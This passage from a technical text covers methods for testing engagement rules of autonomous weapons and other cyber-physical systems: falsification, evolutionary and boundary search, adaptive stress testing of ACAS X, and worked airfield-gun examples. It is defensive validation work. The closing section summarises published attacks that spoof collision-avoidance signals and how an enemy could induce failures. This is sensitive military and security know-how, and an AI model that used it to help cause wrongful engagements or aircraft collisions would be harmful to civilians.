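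This drone's conditions for engaging a target probably explain the result. The paper lists the camera's confidence, several views from different angles and a consistent label from one frame to the next. These all help establish whether the object is a target, but none concerns who is standing beside it. Since the drone recognised civilians well, the fault is most likely in the engagement rule rather than the vision system. This is an inference, because the paper introduces the list with the word "include", so the software may have had other conditions that failed to work.

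REBAR could settle the matter by replacing the drone's camera with the simulator's perfect information about what is where. The team describes this option but reports no such comparison for the bystander failures.

The low difficulty ratings may also be misleading. If the ratings for this attribute combine the number of civilians with their distance, a scene with one bystander could be rated easy even if that person were standing right next to the target. The main finding doesn't depend on these ratings, because a drone with no condition about bystanders would mark targets near them in any scene.

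This failure would have been easy to miss in an ordinary trial, because a commander who asked only whether the drone found and marked its targets would have judged the trial a success. The team found the problem because it had written a separate check for bystanders before the runs began and had put civilians in the scenes.

### Why REBAR's scores come in pairs

REBAR gives each attribute a score and a "confidence". This confidence is a pass rate and has nothing to do with a classifier's confidence that a track is hostile. The score is the lowest difficulty among the observations that the drone passed. Diller and colleagues show how the two work with an invented attribute made up of two behaviours and three observations:

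| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation 1, difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Observation 2, difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Observation 3, difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Score of first behaviour (observations 1 and 2) | 30 | 80 |
| Score of second behaviour (observation 3) | 50 | 50 |
| Score of the attribute | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 66% |

The drone did worse in the second run, but its score rose from 30 to 50. It failed the easiest observation, which removed that observation from the calculation and raised the lowest difficulty among the passes. If it had also failed observation 3, its score would have risen to 80, with a confidence of 33%.

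A buyer who ranked drones by score alone would therefore prefer the one that fails easy tasks. Ranking by confidence alone is also misleading, because a developer can reach 100% by testing only in easy scenes. Readers need both numbers because a score of 50 at 66% confidence indicates a different weakness from a score of 30 at 100%.

Averaging the score and confidence over several runs can still hide a failure. These two runs average a score of 40 and a confidence of 83%, which does not show what the drone failed to do or when. Combining several attributes can also hide failures. If a drone always passes on four attributes but spares bystanders in only one run in ten, its overall confidence is 82% when all five count equally. The bystander failures were visible in the drone test because the team reported that attribute separately.

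The paper's formula for confidence also doesn't match its table. The formula defines the confidence of each item as the share of the items directly below it that have a score. In the second run both behaviours have a score, because each contains at least one pass, so the formula gives the attribute a confidence of 100%. The table's 66% comes from counting the three observations instead. Counting observations is much safer, because under the formula the failure would no longer show one level above where it happened.

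The team acknowledges two limits that affect anyone who wants to reuse REBAR. Breaking the principles down takes a great deal of work from people who understand both robots and the mission, and a simulator cannot test hardware such as a physical kill switch.

REBAR also samples its scenarios rather than steering towards failures. The sampling plan fixes all the configurations in advance, so a near miss in one does not affect the choice of the next. This was enough for the drone, which failed often, but would not be enough for a rule that fails in one scenario in 100,000. A random sample of 215 scenarios would have about a 0.2% chance of including a failure of that rule.

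## Searching for scenarios in which the rule fails

A directed search, which steers towards failures, repeats four steps:

1. Propose one or more scenarios.
2. Run them in the simulator.
3. Score each run with the failure criterion.
4. Use the scores to propose the next scenarios.

The loop stops when it finds a failure or when the computing budget runs out. Search methods differ mainly in the fourth step.

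### Four runs by hand

Suppose a crowd near the airfield is walking at 50 metres a minute along a road towards the place where a drone's wreckage would most likely land. The software counts people using a population map that shows where the crowd was at the last update. If the gun fires when the crowd is at the landing point, expected deaths are 0.5. They fall by 0.1 for every 100 metres between the crowd and that point, reaching zero at 500 metres.

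The drone is hostile, the classifier outputs 0.97, and less than 20 seconds remain, so only the harm condition can stop the shot. As before, a negative score means the gun fired even though the true expected harm was above 0.1.

| Run | Crowd's distance | Age of map | Reported harm | True harm | Gun | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 0 min | 0.20 | 0.20 | Holds fire | +0.10 |
| 2 | 200 m | 0 min | 0.30 | 0.30 | Holds fire | +0.20 |
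| 3 | 300 m | 1 min | 0.15 | 0.20 | Holds fire | +0.05 |
| 4 | 300 m | 3 min | 0.05 | 0.20 | Fires | −0.02 |

Moving the crowd closer in run 2 puts more people at risk, but the score rises because an up-to-date map shows the extra danger and the gun is further from firing. The search therefore moves the crowd back to 300 metres and increases the age of the map instead. When the map is one minute old, the score has halved. When it is three minutes old, it still shows the crowd at 450 metres, and the gun fires even though the harm is twice the permitted level.

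A person searching for failures would probably have kept moving the crowd closer to the landing point. The rule handles that case correctly every time when the map is up to date.

### Falsification by optimisation

Falsification is a search for a scenario that violates a stated requirement. It lowers the failure score J(x) with the aim of finding a scenario x in the scenario space for which J(x) < 0. The search needs only the score, so it works even when testers cannot read the weapon's code.

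Hill climbing, the simplest version, can get stuck because it accepts a change only if the score falls. Suppose the crowd is at 410 metres and the map is fresh, which scores 0.01. The search can move the crowd by 20 metres or age the map by one minute, but not both at once. The three possible changes score 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01. None is below the current score, so the search stops without finding that the gun would fire wrongly with the crowd at 390 metres and a map one minute old.

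Simulated annealing escapes many of these traps by sometimes accepting a change that makes no progress or even raises the score:

```
x = a random scenario
T = starting temperature
repeat until the budget runs out:
    y = x with a small random change
    run y and calculate J(y)
    if J(y) < 0: report y and stop
    if J(y) <= J(x): x = y
    otherwise: x = y with probability exp(-(J(y) - J(x)) / T)
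    lower T slightly
```

The search accepts a 0.02 rise in the score 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.02, but less than 2% of the time at 0.005. It therefore explores widely at first and narrows as the temperature falls.

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes several civilian tools for this kind of search. One, S-TaLiRo, lets engineers write a requirement in a formal language that can express timing, then converts it into a score that it passes to an optimiser. Researchers testing self-driving cars have used it with simulated annealing as the optimiser and collision speed as the score, to look for crashes that the car only just fails to avoid.

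Falsification works well when the score falls steadily on the way to a failure, but badly when the score is flat. When the crowd is more than 500 metres away, for example, the true harm is zero and every run scores 0.10, so the score gives the search no direction until it happens to bring the crowd within that distance. The score also doesn't measure how likely a scenario is, such as whether a three-minute-old map is routine or almost unheard of.

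### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search works on a whole population of scenarios at once. It keeps those that came closest to failing, combines them in pairs and adds random changes:

```
population = 100 random scenarios
repeat for 200 generations:
    run and score every scenario
    parents = the 50 with the lowest scores
    children = 50 mixtures of two parents, with a few random changes
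    population = parents + children
```

Combining two scenarios that passed can produce one that fails. In one parent scenario, the crowd is at 450 metres and the map is six minutes old. The gun is right to fire because the true harm is only 0.05. In the other, the crowd is at 300 metres and the map is one minute old, so the gun holds fire. Both score 0.05. A child scenario with the second parent's crowd distance and the first parent's map age has a true harm of 0.20 but a reported harm of zero, so the gun fires.

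The search can also use two measures without combining them, so the tester doesn't have to choose weights. The failure score doesn't measure severity, so a tester can add true harm as a second measure. The search then keeps a scenario unless another is at least as bad on both measures and worse on one. The scenarios it keeps range from near misses over a dense crowd to clear failures over a few people.

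Evolutionary search works fairly well with uneven scores, and a cluster of computers can run each generation in parallel. Its main drawback is the number of runs it needs. A population of 100 over 200 generations takes 20,000 runs if the computer scores every member each time. The population also tends to fill up with near-copies of its best member.

### Boundary search

A performance boundary is a place in the scenario space where a small change in the situation sharply changes what the system does. Boundary search looks for these places rather than the lowest score. It fits a fast model to the finished runs, uses the model to rate thousands of untried scenarios, and runs only the highest-rated ones.

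Mullins's main version rates each candidate by looking at the finished runs nearest to it:

information = (variety of their outcomes)^g × (average distance to them)^v

The exponents g and v set the balance between refining a known boundary and exploring elsewhere. If outcomes are categories, variety is the share of pairs of neighbours whose outcomes differ. In this invented example, both exponents are 1 and every parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

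| Candidate | Outcomes of the five nearest runs | Variety | Average distance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 correct refusals, 2 wrongful shots | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 4 correct refusals, 1 wrongful shot | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| C | 5 correct refusals | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The search runs scenario B first. B's neighbours agree more than A's do, but they are twice as far away, so running B gives more new information.

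Another version of the search fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then samples scenarios where the predicted result changes steeply and the uncertainty is high. The model's computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so it is impractical for very large searches.

A boundary search produces pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes. For example, with the crowd at 300 metres, the airfield gun correctly holds fire when the map is 1.9 minutes old but wrongly fires when the map is 2.1 minutes old. An engineer can learn from this pair how recent the map must be at that distance, but could not learn it from a single failure at three minutes.

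Candidate C shows what the method can miss. Its five neighbours all behaved alike, so the formula gives it zero however far away they are. A small pocket of wrongful shots inside a large safe region will therefore go unnoticed unless one of the early runs lands in it. The search also concentrates on the edges of a failure region, while the worst harm may be well inside. For example, the expected harm is 0.5 when the crowd is at the landing point and the map is ten minutes old, but that case is far from the nearest boundary.

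If the classifier occasionally mislabels an object at random, a single odd result makes nearby scenarios look like a boundary between outcomes, and the search wastes runs there. Mullins found that errors scattered across the whole scenario space were the hardest kind of noise for his method to handle.

### Finding different failures

A search that only minimizes a score tends to find the same failure many times. Once it has found the failure caused by the outdated map, small shifts in the crowd's position will produce hundreds more wrongful shots, and engineers will learn almost nothing from the last few hundred. The search may never find the failure involving the light aircraft in low sun, which has a different cause.

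Mullins criticises earlier falsification methods for stopping at one failure and using any further runs to refine it. He was arguing for his own method, and testers can always restart a falsifier from a different point. But the new search may well find the same failure again.

One remedy is to penalise scenarios close to failures that the search has already recorded:

new score = J(x) + w × (number of recorded failures within distance r of x)

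With w at 0.1, the penalty raises the score of a wrongful shot near three known failures from −0.02 to 0.28, so the search leaves the area. The distance r is hard to choose. If it is too small, the search moves just outside the penalised area and finds the same fault again. If it is too large, the search may miss a different fault nearby.

Distance in the scenario space is also a poor guide to whether two failures have the same cause. A system might fire on a crowd at 300 metres with a three-minute-old map and on a crowd at 50 metres with a nine-minute-old map. These scenarios are far apart, but the outdated map causes both failures. Testers can check this by rerunning each failure with a fresh map and grouping the ones that disappear. The next search can then keep the map fresh and look for failures with other causes.

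Mullins groups runs by what the vehicle did. His software identified 153 distinct groups in 853,000 simulated missions of an underwater vehicle, scored on 66 detailed measures. It could locate the boundaries between these groups only roughly, because the search was guided by the main scores and produced few runs near the finer boundaries. He recommends a second round of simulations around the behaviours that matter most.

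### Automated red teaming in Singapore

The military studies published so far mostly searched for lost battles. None of those described here searched for wrongful engagements.

In military exercises, a red team plays the enemy. Automated red teaming uses an evolutionary search to do part of that job. *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming* (Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2010) traces the method to Ilachinski's 2004 work on simulated combat, and the name to a 2007 paper by Choo, Chua and Tay. Singapore's DSO National Laboratories then built a software framework for it. Most early studies varied fewer than 20 settings for the simulated troops, such as how aggressive they were or how closely they kept together.

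Decraene's group, working in Singapore with a researcher from DSO, let the search vary the attackers' movements as well. In the scenario, seven patrol vessels protected ten anchored merchant ships from five attacking boats. The group set the evolutionary search to minimize both the number of merchant ships left afloat and the number of attackers lost. Each search ran for 200 generations of 100 scenarios, and the simulator repeated each scenario 30 times to average out chance, for a total of 600,000 simulated battles. The group ran six searches.

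The group had expected complicated plans, but almost all of the 139 best plans the searches produced were very simple. They suspected that the anchorage was too small for complicated plans, so they enlarged it, doubled the number of merchant ships and reduced the attackers to one. After these changes, 43 of the 46 best plans were more complicated. This supports their explanation, although the changes to the number of ships and attackers may also have contributed.

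They also found a likely mistake in an earlier study, which had reported an ideal level of complexity for the attackers' plans. Its simulated battles had probably ended before the boats could finish longer plans, so an effect of the time limit could have been mistaken for a fact about naval defence. Testers of an engagement rule face the same danger, because a search finds failures caused by the simulator's quirks as readily as those caused by the weapon's faults.

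Other studies, including one by Choo and colleagues in 2009, vary both sides in turn. The defenders adapt to the attackers, who then adapt to the new defence. According to Decraene and colleagues, this co-evolution explores a wider range of scenarios and may help a search escape dead ends, but it needs far more computing. A defence that holds up against many attacks may also do only moderately well against each one.

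All these searches looked for lost battles. In the anchorage study, a merchant ship counted as lost no matter who sank it, so the score would not have shown whether a patrol boat had fired on a ship it was meant to protect. Changing the score to count only such shots would be easy, but making the simulation good enough is harder. Decraene and colleagues list gravity and wind among the details that simple combat models can omit, but estimating where wreckage will land requires both.

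### RAPT and the field tests at Keyport

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) is the best-documented military use of boundary search. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built it to help Pentagon test ranges choose the few live trials they can run of each autonomous vehicle. The searches covered navigation and safety failures in unarmed underwater vehicles, not lost battles or wrongful engagements.

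In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) first tried the method on mathematical functions with known boundaries. With the Gaussian process, the search covered nearly all of a boundary in less than half the runs that Latin hypercube sampling needed. The later version based on nearest runs did better still. In the dissertation, it took about 500 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries in a function with two inputs, compared with 1,100 for an evenly spread sample. With three inputs, the figures were 12,100 and 26,200. The search saved a little over half the runs in both cases, but adding the third input increased the number of runs needed more than 20 times.

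Parameters that have no effect make the problem worse, because they add distance between scenarios that are otherwise similar. When Mullins added up to ten such inputs to the three-input function, the share of runs that landed near a boundary fell by about 90%, and the search did little better than even sampling. He then had the software estimate how strongly each parameter affected the result and shrink the range of those with little effect. With that correction, the share fell by only about 15%.

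The larger simulation had 18 parameters, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the time window in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. The vehicle had to finish a survey, stay out of a no-go area and return safely. APL deliberately gave the vehicle imperfect decision-making so that there would be boundaries to find. The team obtained 850,000 valid runs from even sampling and 883,000 from boundary search.

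Boundary search improved the variety of the results more than their precision. The share of samples on the most common type of boundary fell by 20%, while the share on each rarer type rose by at least 50%. The average distance to a boundary fell by only about 10%.

Some of the pairs were still instructive. In one, shortening the transmission time window helped the vehicle finish its mission because it gave up sooner on a barrier it could not get around and saved enough fuel for the remaining work. However, it then crossed the no-go area on the way home and failed the safety check.

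In November 2017 the team tested the method in the water at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington, using a vehicle about 1.5 metres long. Before the trials, RAPT generated 150,000 scenarios with 13 parameters, 30,000 for a broad search and 120,000 for the adaptive one. About 123,000 of the simulations ran successfully. The simulated vehicle completed its mission in 93% of these but broke a safety requirement in 57%, so a test that measured only mission success would have made it look almost ready.

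The team had time for at most 24 trials. They chose five boundary pairs, each testing a different behaviour, and planned to run every scenario twice. They also simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario and found that most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original search had indicated. Some were close to boundaries the search had not found.

| Pair | What changed across the boundary | Result on the water |
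|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the vehicle entered a no-go area beside a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| 2 | Whether it abandoned a waypoint near a no-go area | Boundary confirmed, but the rest of the route differed |
| 3 | How much of the survey it finished before leaving to transmit | Confirmed after the team changed the time window |
| 4 | Whether it went back to the survey after transmitting | Confirmed after the team reduced the battery charge, but the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
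| 5 | Whether it transmitted before starting the survey | Matched the simulation, but unsafe weather allowed only one run of the pair |

The tidal data bore almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle did not travel at the simulated speed. The dissertation says in one passage that it was faster than simulated and in another that it was slower. These errors shifted every boundary in roughly the same direction, so for pairs 3 and 4, both scenarios in each pair fell on the same side of the boundary. The team had prepared for this because the extra simulations had shown how sensitive those pairs were.

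Mullins considers the trials a success and says nobody had previously used search-based testing to design field tests. The trials are good evidence that the boundaries were real, but weaker evidence that the simulator placed them accurately, since two of the five pairs worked only after manual changes. At the airfield, an error of that kind might mean the gun starts firing wrongly when the map is one minute old instead of two.

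### LANTERN and rare events

A failure can be rare because few scenarios produce it, as with a camera that fails when the sun is within two degrees of an aircraft. It can also be rare because it happens only occasionally in a scenario that usually ends well, as with a radar that swaps two labels once in a thousand identical runs. A search that averages repeated runs will hide this second kind of failure.

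LANTERN (*Low-cost Adaptive exploratioN to Track down Extreme, Rare events using Numerical optimization*) is a method for finding both kinds of rare event in military simulations. It grew out of a thesis defended at Georgia Tech in 2023 and is described in *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024). The method builds on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the finished runs and chooses the next one by weighing predicted results against uncertainty. An analyst starts with a broad sample, runs a standard search, and then uses specialised searches for whichever kind of rare event might still be missing.

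The first demonstration simulated aircraft facing air defences. It varied one input and used the aircraft's survival rate, which had three separate peaks, as the score. A standard Bayesian search found one peak and kept searching around it. A search called PIONEER, which divides up the input range and penalises peaks it has already found, went on to search for others. Over eight repetitions it found 88% of the peaks, using about 3% as many simulations as the random sampling that had located them.

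The second demonstration used air combat between two groups of four fighters, scored by how far missiles missed. A search method called VarBO concentrated on settings where results varied unusually widely between repeated runs. On the same budget, it found 140% more extreme chance results than random sampling. In the search that the article illustrates, however, it found only one of the two regions where such results occurred, because no early run had produced an extreme result in the other.

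These searches looked for unusually good or bad battle results, not wrongful engagements. Both demonstrations also varied only one input, so the efficiency gains may not carry over to a rule with ten parameters. The distinction between the two kinds of rarity still applies, because a tester who sees only the average score of 30 repetitions could miss the one in which a gun fires on a light aircraft.

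### The 20,000-scenario wargame study

*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, tested three AI players of Atlatl, a wargame played on a hexagonal grid. Two followed scripts, and the third, Pascal, was a neural network trained on the scenario used in the test.

The study first generated 20,000 varied scenarios by Latin hypercube sampling and scored each player by comparing its results with those of a reference match. It used these scores to calculate Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the results each parameter accounts for. A local search then made small changes to scenarios and kept those that hurt the player most. This search cut performance by up to 65%. It lowered performance more than differential evolution, a common evolutionary method, and used less computing.

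The 20,000 scenarios showed which parameters mattered, but the directed search produced the 65% drop. That figure is a maximum, not an average over the three players.

The scripted players did worst when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed. Pascal was more sensitive to game length and unfamiliar terrain, which is unsurprising for a network trained on one scenario. Because the scores came from match results, the study tested for lost battles, and a player could have done well without having to tell civilians from soldiers.

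## Finding the failures most likely to occur

The worst scenario a search can find may be too improbable to matter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that in many fields a simulator can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test car's lane too late for anyone to react. At the airfield, a search for the greatest harm might return a case where the system fires on a full airliner flying low over the grandstand with a dead identification signal while every sensor misreads it. Engineers could prevent that shot and still miss a failure that happens every month.

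Judging whether a repair is worth making also requires knowing how likely the failure is, which a list of failures without probabilities doesn't show. Suppose the gun can shoot down a light aircraft with two people aboard, and a higher confidence threshold would prevent this. The higher threshold would also let through one more hostile drone in every 1,000, and each of those kills one person on average. Over 100,000 hostile drones, the change leads to 100 more deaths. It saves two people if the wrong shot would have happened once in that time, and 400 if it would have happened 200 times.

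*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails overall.

### The most probable path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The simulator advances in short steps, and at each step it normally draws random disturbances, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pilot's turn, from a probability model. In adaptive stress testing, the search chooses the disturbances instead. It tries to maximise

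p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure,

where x is the disturbance at each step and s is the state of the simulation at that moment.

The airfield gun could fire at a light aircraft in at least two ways. In the first, the aircraft's identification signal fails (probability 0.01) and the camera misreads its outline (0.02). In the second, a hostile drone crosses the aircraft's path, the radar misses a sweep and swaps their labels, low sun stops the camera from correcting the swap, and the operator is too busy to notice. Each of the four events in the second has a probability of 0.1.

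| | Signal failure | Crossing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the events | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Multiplied together | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −8.52 | −9.21 |

The signal failure is twice as probable, so the search ranks it higher, even though each event in the other sequence is fairly common. A full calculation also includes the probability that other events do not occur. For the signal failure, the probability that none of the four crossing events occurs is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which lowers its total to about 0.00013. The probability of the crossing-drone sequence falls only to 0.000097, so the order stays the same.

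All of this assumes that the events are independent, which they may not be. During a raid, hostile drones are more likely to cross civil traffic and operators are more likely to be busy. If the operator is busy half the time when a drone crosses, the crossing sequence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0005, and becomes the more probable failure. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but let the probability of each disturbance depend on the simulation's state. Testers can therefore model a raid by including it in the state.

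### The reward

Search programs of this kind maximise a sum of rewards, so the method adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Lee and colleagues use three rewards:

- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability;
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus of zero or more;
- at the end of a run that does not fail, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.

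The penalty for a run without a failure must be large. A run in which nothing unusual happens scores close to zero for its disturbances. With a penalty of 5, it would total −5, higher than both failures in the table, so the search would learn to avoid failures. With a penalty of 1,000, any failure in the table scores higher than any run without one, and the search then compares the failures by probability. The airfield's failure score of 0.02 for a near miss is far too small to use as the penalty by itself. Testers could use 1,000 plus 100 times the score, which penalizes every safe run heavily and still guides the search toward failures.

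*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) builds the same objective from a reward of zero for a failure and a large fixed penalty for a run without one, with miss distance as an optional term. The formula's signs need checking before reuse. As printed, it has a minus sign before a term described as proportional to the log-probability, which would reward improbable disturbances, the opposite of the aim explained in the text.

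### How the search maximises it

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far and repeats four steps:

1. Start at the beginning of the run and follow the tree, choosing at each point a disturbance that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
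3. Finish the run with random disturbances drawn from the probability model.
4. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average for every choice along the way.

In the first step, the search picks the disturbance with the highest value of

average total reward + c × √(ln N ÷ n),

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried that disturbance there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose one disturbance has averaged −200 over 50 tries and another −250 over two. With c at 100, as in the aircraft tests, their values are −172 and −109, so the search tries the neglected one again. The second term shrinks as n grows, and the averages gradually take over.

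A continuous quantity such as a turn rate has infinitely many possible values, so the search also limits how many it tries at each point. With the settings from the aircraft tests, it tries at most about 25 different disturbances at a point it has visited 100 times.

The search does not need access to the simulator's internal state. It sets the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. This would help where a manufacturer supplies only a compiled program, although the simulator must still output the probability of each disturbance.

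Other forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, can replace the tree search. Koren and colleagues describe a test of a simulated self-driving car in which a neural network controls a pedestrian at a crosswalk and the errors in the car's sensors. Penalizing the network for the final distance between the pedestrian and the car leads it to move the pedestrian towards the car early in training, so it finds collisions sooner.

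### Stress tests of ACAS X

The best-documented use of the method is in civil aviation. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. It succeeds TCAS, which large airliners already carry. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee's team prototypes of ACAS X to test.

A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

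For encounters between two aircraft, the team drew 100 starting positions from a statistical model of American air traffic, choosing ones likely to lead to a near collision, and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. For three aircraft, which started on a circle and flew towards its centre, the team ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions, and the search found a near collision from 25 of them. These are not accident rates, because the starting positions were dangerous and the search steered towards near collisions. Where the search found no near collision, the team could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

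Most of the failures between two aircraft had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot was below the other plane when starting to climb. Others involved very fast turns, a sudden dive or climb towards a passing aircraft, or a pilot who briefly flew against the instruction. ACAS X resolved most cases where a pilot flew against the instruction, and those it failed to resolve usually involved a very aggressive manoeuvre.

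The most useful finding involved encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed them all to keep the same climb rate, so they closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it, but the result showed that the search could find a design fault without knowing how the software worked. Lee and colleagues reported their results to the developers to guide the design and assess the remaining risk, but they don't name any change to ACAS X that resulted from the search.

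Each reported failure has a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the coordination fault. A density measures how tightly probability is packed around a value and is not itself a probability. It can rank similar runs under one model, but it does not show how many flights would pass before the failure occurred. These two figures cannot safely be compared because they come from different traffic models with different numbers of aircraft.

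The team also compared the search with plain random sampling on the same laptop. The search found more near collisions when given more computing time, while sampling found none with any of the computing times tried.

In the tests, the simulated sensors had no errors, and the pilots always obeyed TCAS instructions after a fixed delay. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed air traffic control instead of its TCAS instruction. The search could not have produced that accident, because its simulated pilots always eventually obeyed. A test of the airfield gun would have to let the search vary the sensor errors, or it would not find the failure involving the light aircraft in low sun.

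### Work since the ACAS X tests

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that predicts an airliner's path from its route. The search chose waypoints and wind to find failures, defined as curves whose predicted length was wrong by more than ten feet.

| Method, 5,000 runs each | Failures found |
|---|---|
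| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts random sampling towards failures | 24 |
| Plain random sampling | 5 |
| Sampling from a database of real routes | 0 |

The total of 4,394 failures overstates the gain. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from one another, so engineers who received all of them might have had only a few faults to repair. The search also found failures that the other methods missed, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical. The team reported the failures it found to the software's developers.

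According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and large language models. Neither is much like a firing rule.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) objects that the method, like falsification, tends to settle on one failure. Koren and colleagues reply in effect that the most likely failure still sets an upper limit, since every other failure is at most as probable. But that limit applies to each failure separately. If the most likely failure has a probability of 0.0002 and a thousand others have 0.00005 each, those thousand add up to 0.05, 250 times as much. The limit also fails if the search stopped at a failure that was not the most likely, a danger that Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

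*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer method for searching for failures, finding the most likely one and estimating the missing total probability of failure together. Like boundary search, it uses a fast statistical model.

### Likelihood against severity

Lee's reward does not distinguish a severe failure from a mild one. Once the search has found a failure, it only tries to make the path to that failure more probable. This does little harm in aviation, where any near collision is serious, though Katz and colleagues put the chance that one is an actual collision below one in ten. It matters more for the airfield gun, whose failures range from firing a burst at a stray balloon to dropping wreckage on a full grandstand.

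Suppose one failure has a probability of 0.0002 and kills two people, and another has a probability of 0.00001 and kills 100. The second adds more expected deaths (0.001, compared with 0.0004 for the first), but adaptive stress testing would still return the first because it is more likely.

Moss and colleagues included severity in their flight-path test. Their miss distance becomes negative in a failure and falls further as the error grows. They subtract it from the log-probability, and in a failure they multiply the result by 100 as a bonus. This raises the score of severe failures, which have positive totals, but it can lower the score of mild ones, whose totals can be negative. For a run with a log-probability of −60, an error of nine feet, which is a near miss, scores about −70, while an error of 11 feet, which is a failure, scores about −5,000. The search would then move away from the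 failure.

A safer choice is to add the logarithm of the deaths at the end of each failed run. The total is then the logarithm of probability times deaths, so the search ranks failures by expected harm and would return the one that kills 100. But expected harm does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare disasters, a problem it also has in the proportionality threshold. Testers can instead search separately for the most probable failures that kill at least one, ten and 100 people. A commander can then see how the probability falls as the number of deaths rises.

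### From air traffic to war

The accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used in the search. For ACAS X, engineers built traffic models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to Katz and colleagues. One part of such a model describes how encounters begin, and another describes how each aircraft's movements change from moment to moment. Where data are lacking, as for new types of aircraft, the modellers rely on expert judgement.

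Similar records exist for some of an engagement rule's conditions. Weather stations record rain, airports record civil traffic, and maintenance logs show how often identification equipment fails. Combat provides much less data. In Iraq in 2003, for example, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. An event that occurred in none of nine engagements could still have a probability as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The next war may also involve different missiles.

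Small errors in these estimates can change which failure is ranked most likely. If the probability that the light aircraft's identification signal fails is 0.004 instead of 0.01, the probability of the signal-failure scenario drops to 0.00008, below that of the crossing-drone scenario. Where a probability is only an expert's guess, testers should repeat the search with low and high values and keep every failure that ranks first in any search.

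### An enemy who makes rare events common

An enemy can also cause rare events on purpose, a problem that better records would not solve. Collision avoidance has this weakness too, because it relies on radio signals that carry no proof of who sent them. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (2020) notes that TCAS was not designed to work under attack, and that under some conditions false signals could make an aircraft with the system more likely to collide than one without it. In *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) simulated such attacks on the official ACAS X code and triggered false alerts in 44% of runs. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues dispute official advisories that have treated attacks on TCAS as confined to laboratories.

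A model of ordinary traffic would give these events a probability close to zero, so a search for likely failures would miss them. For the airfield, testers can correct this by setting the probability of anything the enemy can cause to 1 and keeping the recorded probabilities for everything else. The enemy might, for example, be able to jam the identification signal, send a drone across the aircraft's path, attack when the sun is low and keep the operator busy with decoys.

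| | By accident | With an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal failure | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 |
| Crossing drone | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The crossing drone is now five times as probable as the signal failure, because only the missed radar sweep is still left to chance. The figures in the last column apply to one attempted attack, not to an ordinary flight, so testers should not add them to accident rates without knowing how often the enemy attacks, which is hard to estimate.

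### Which search to use

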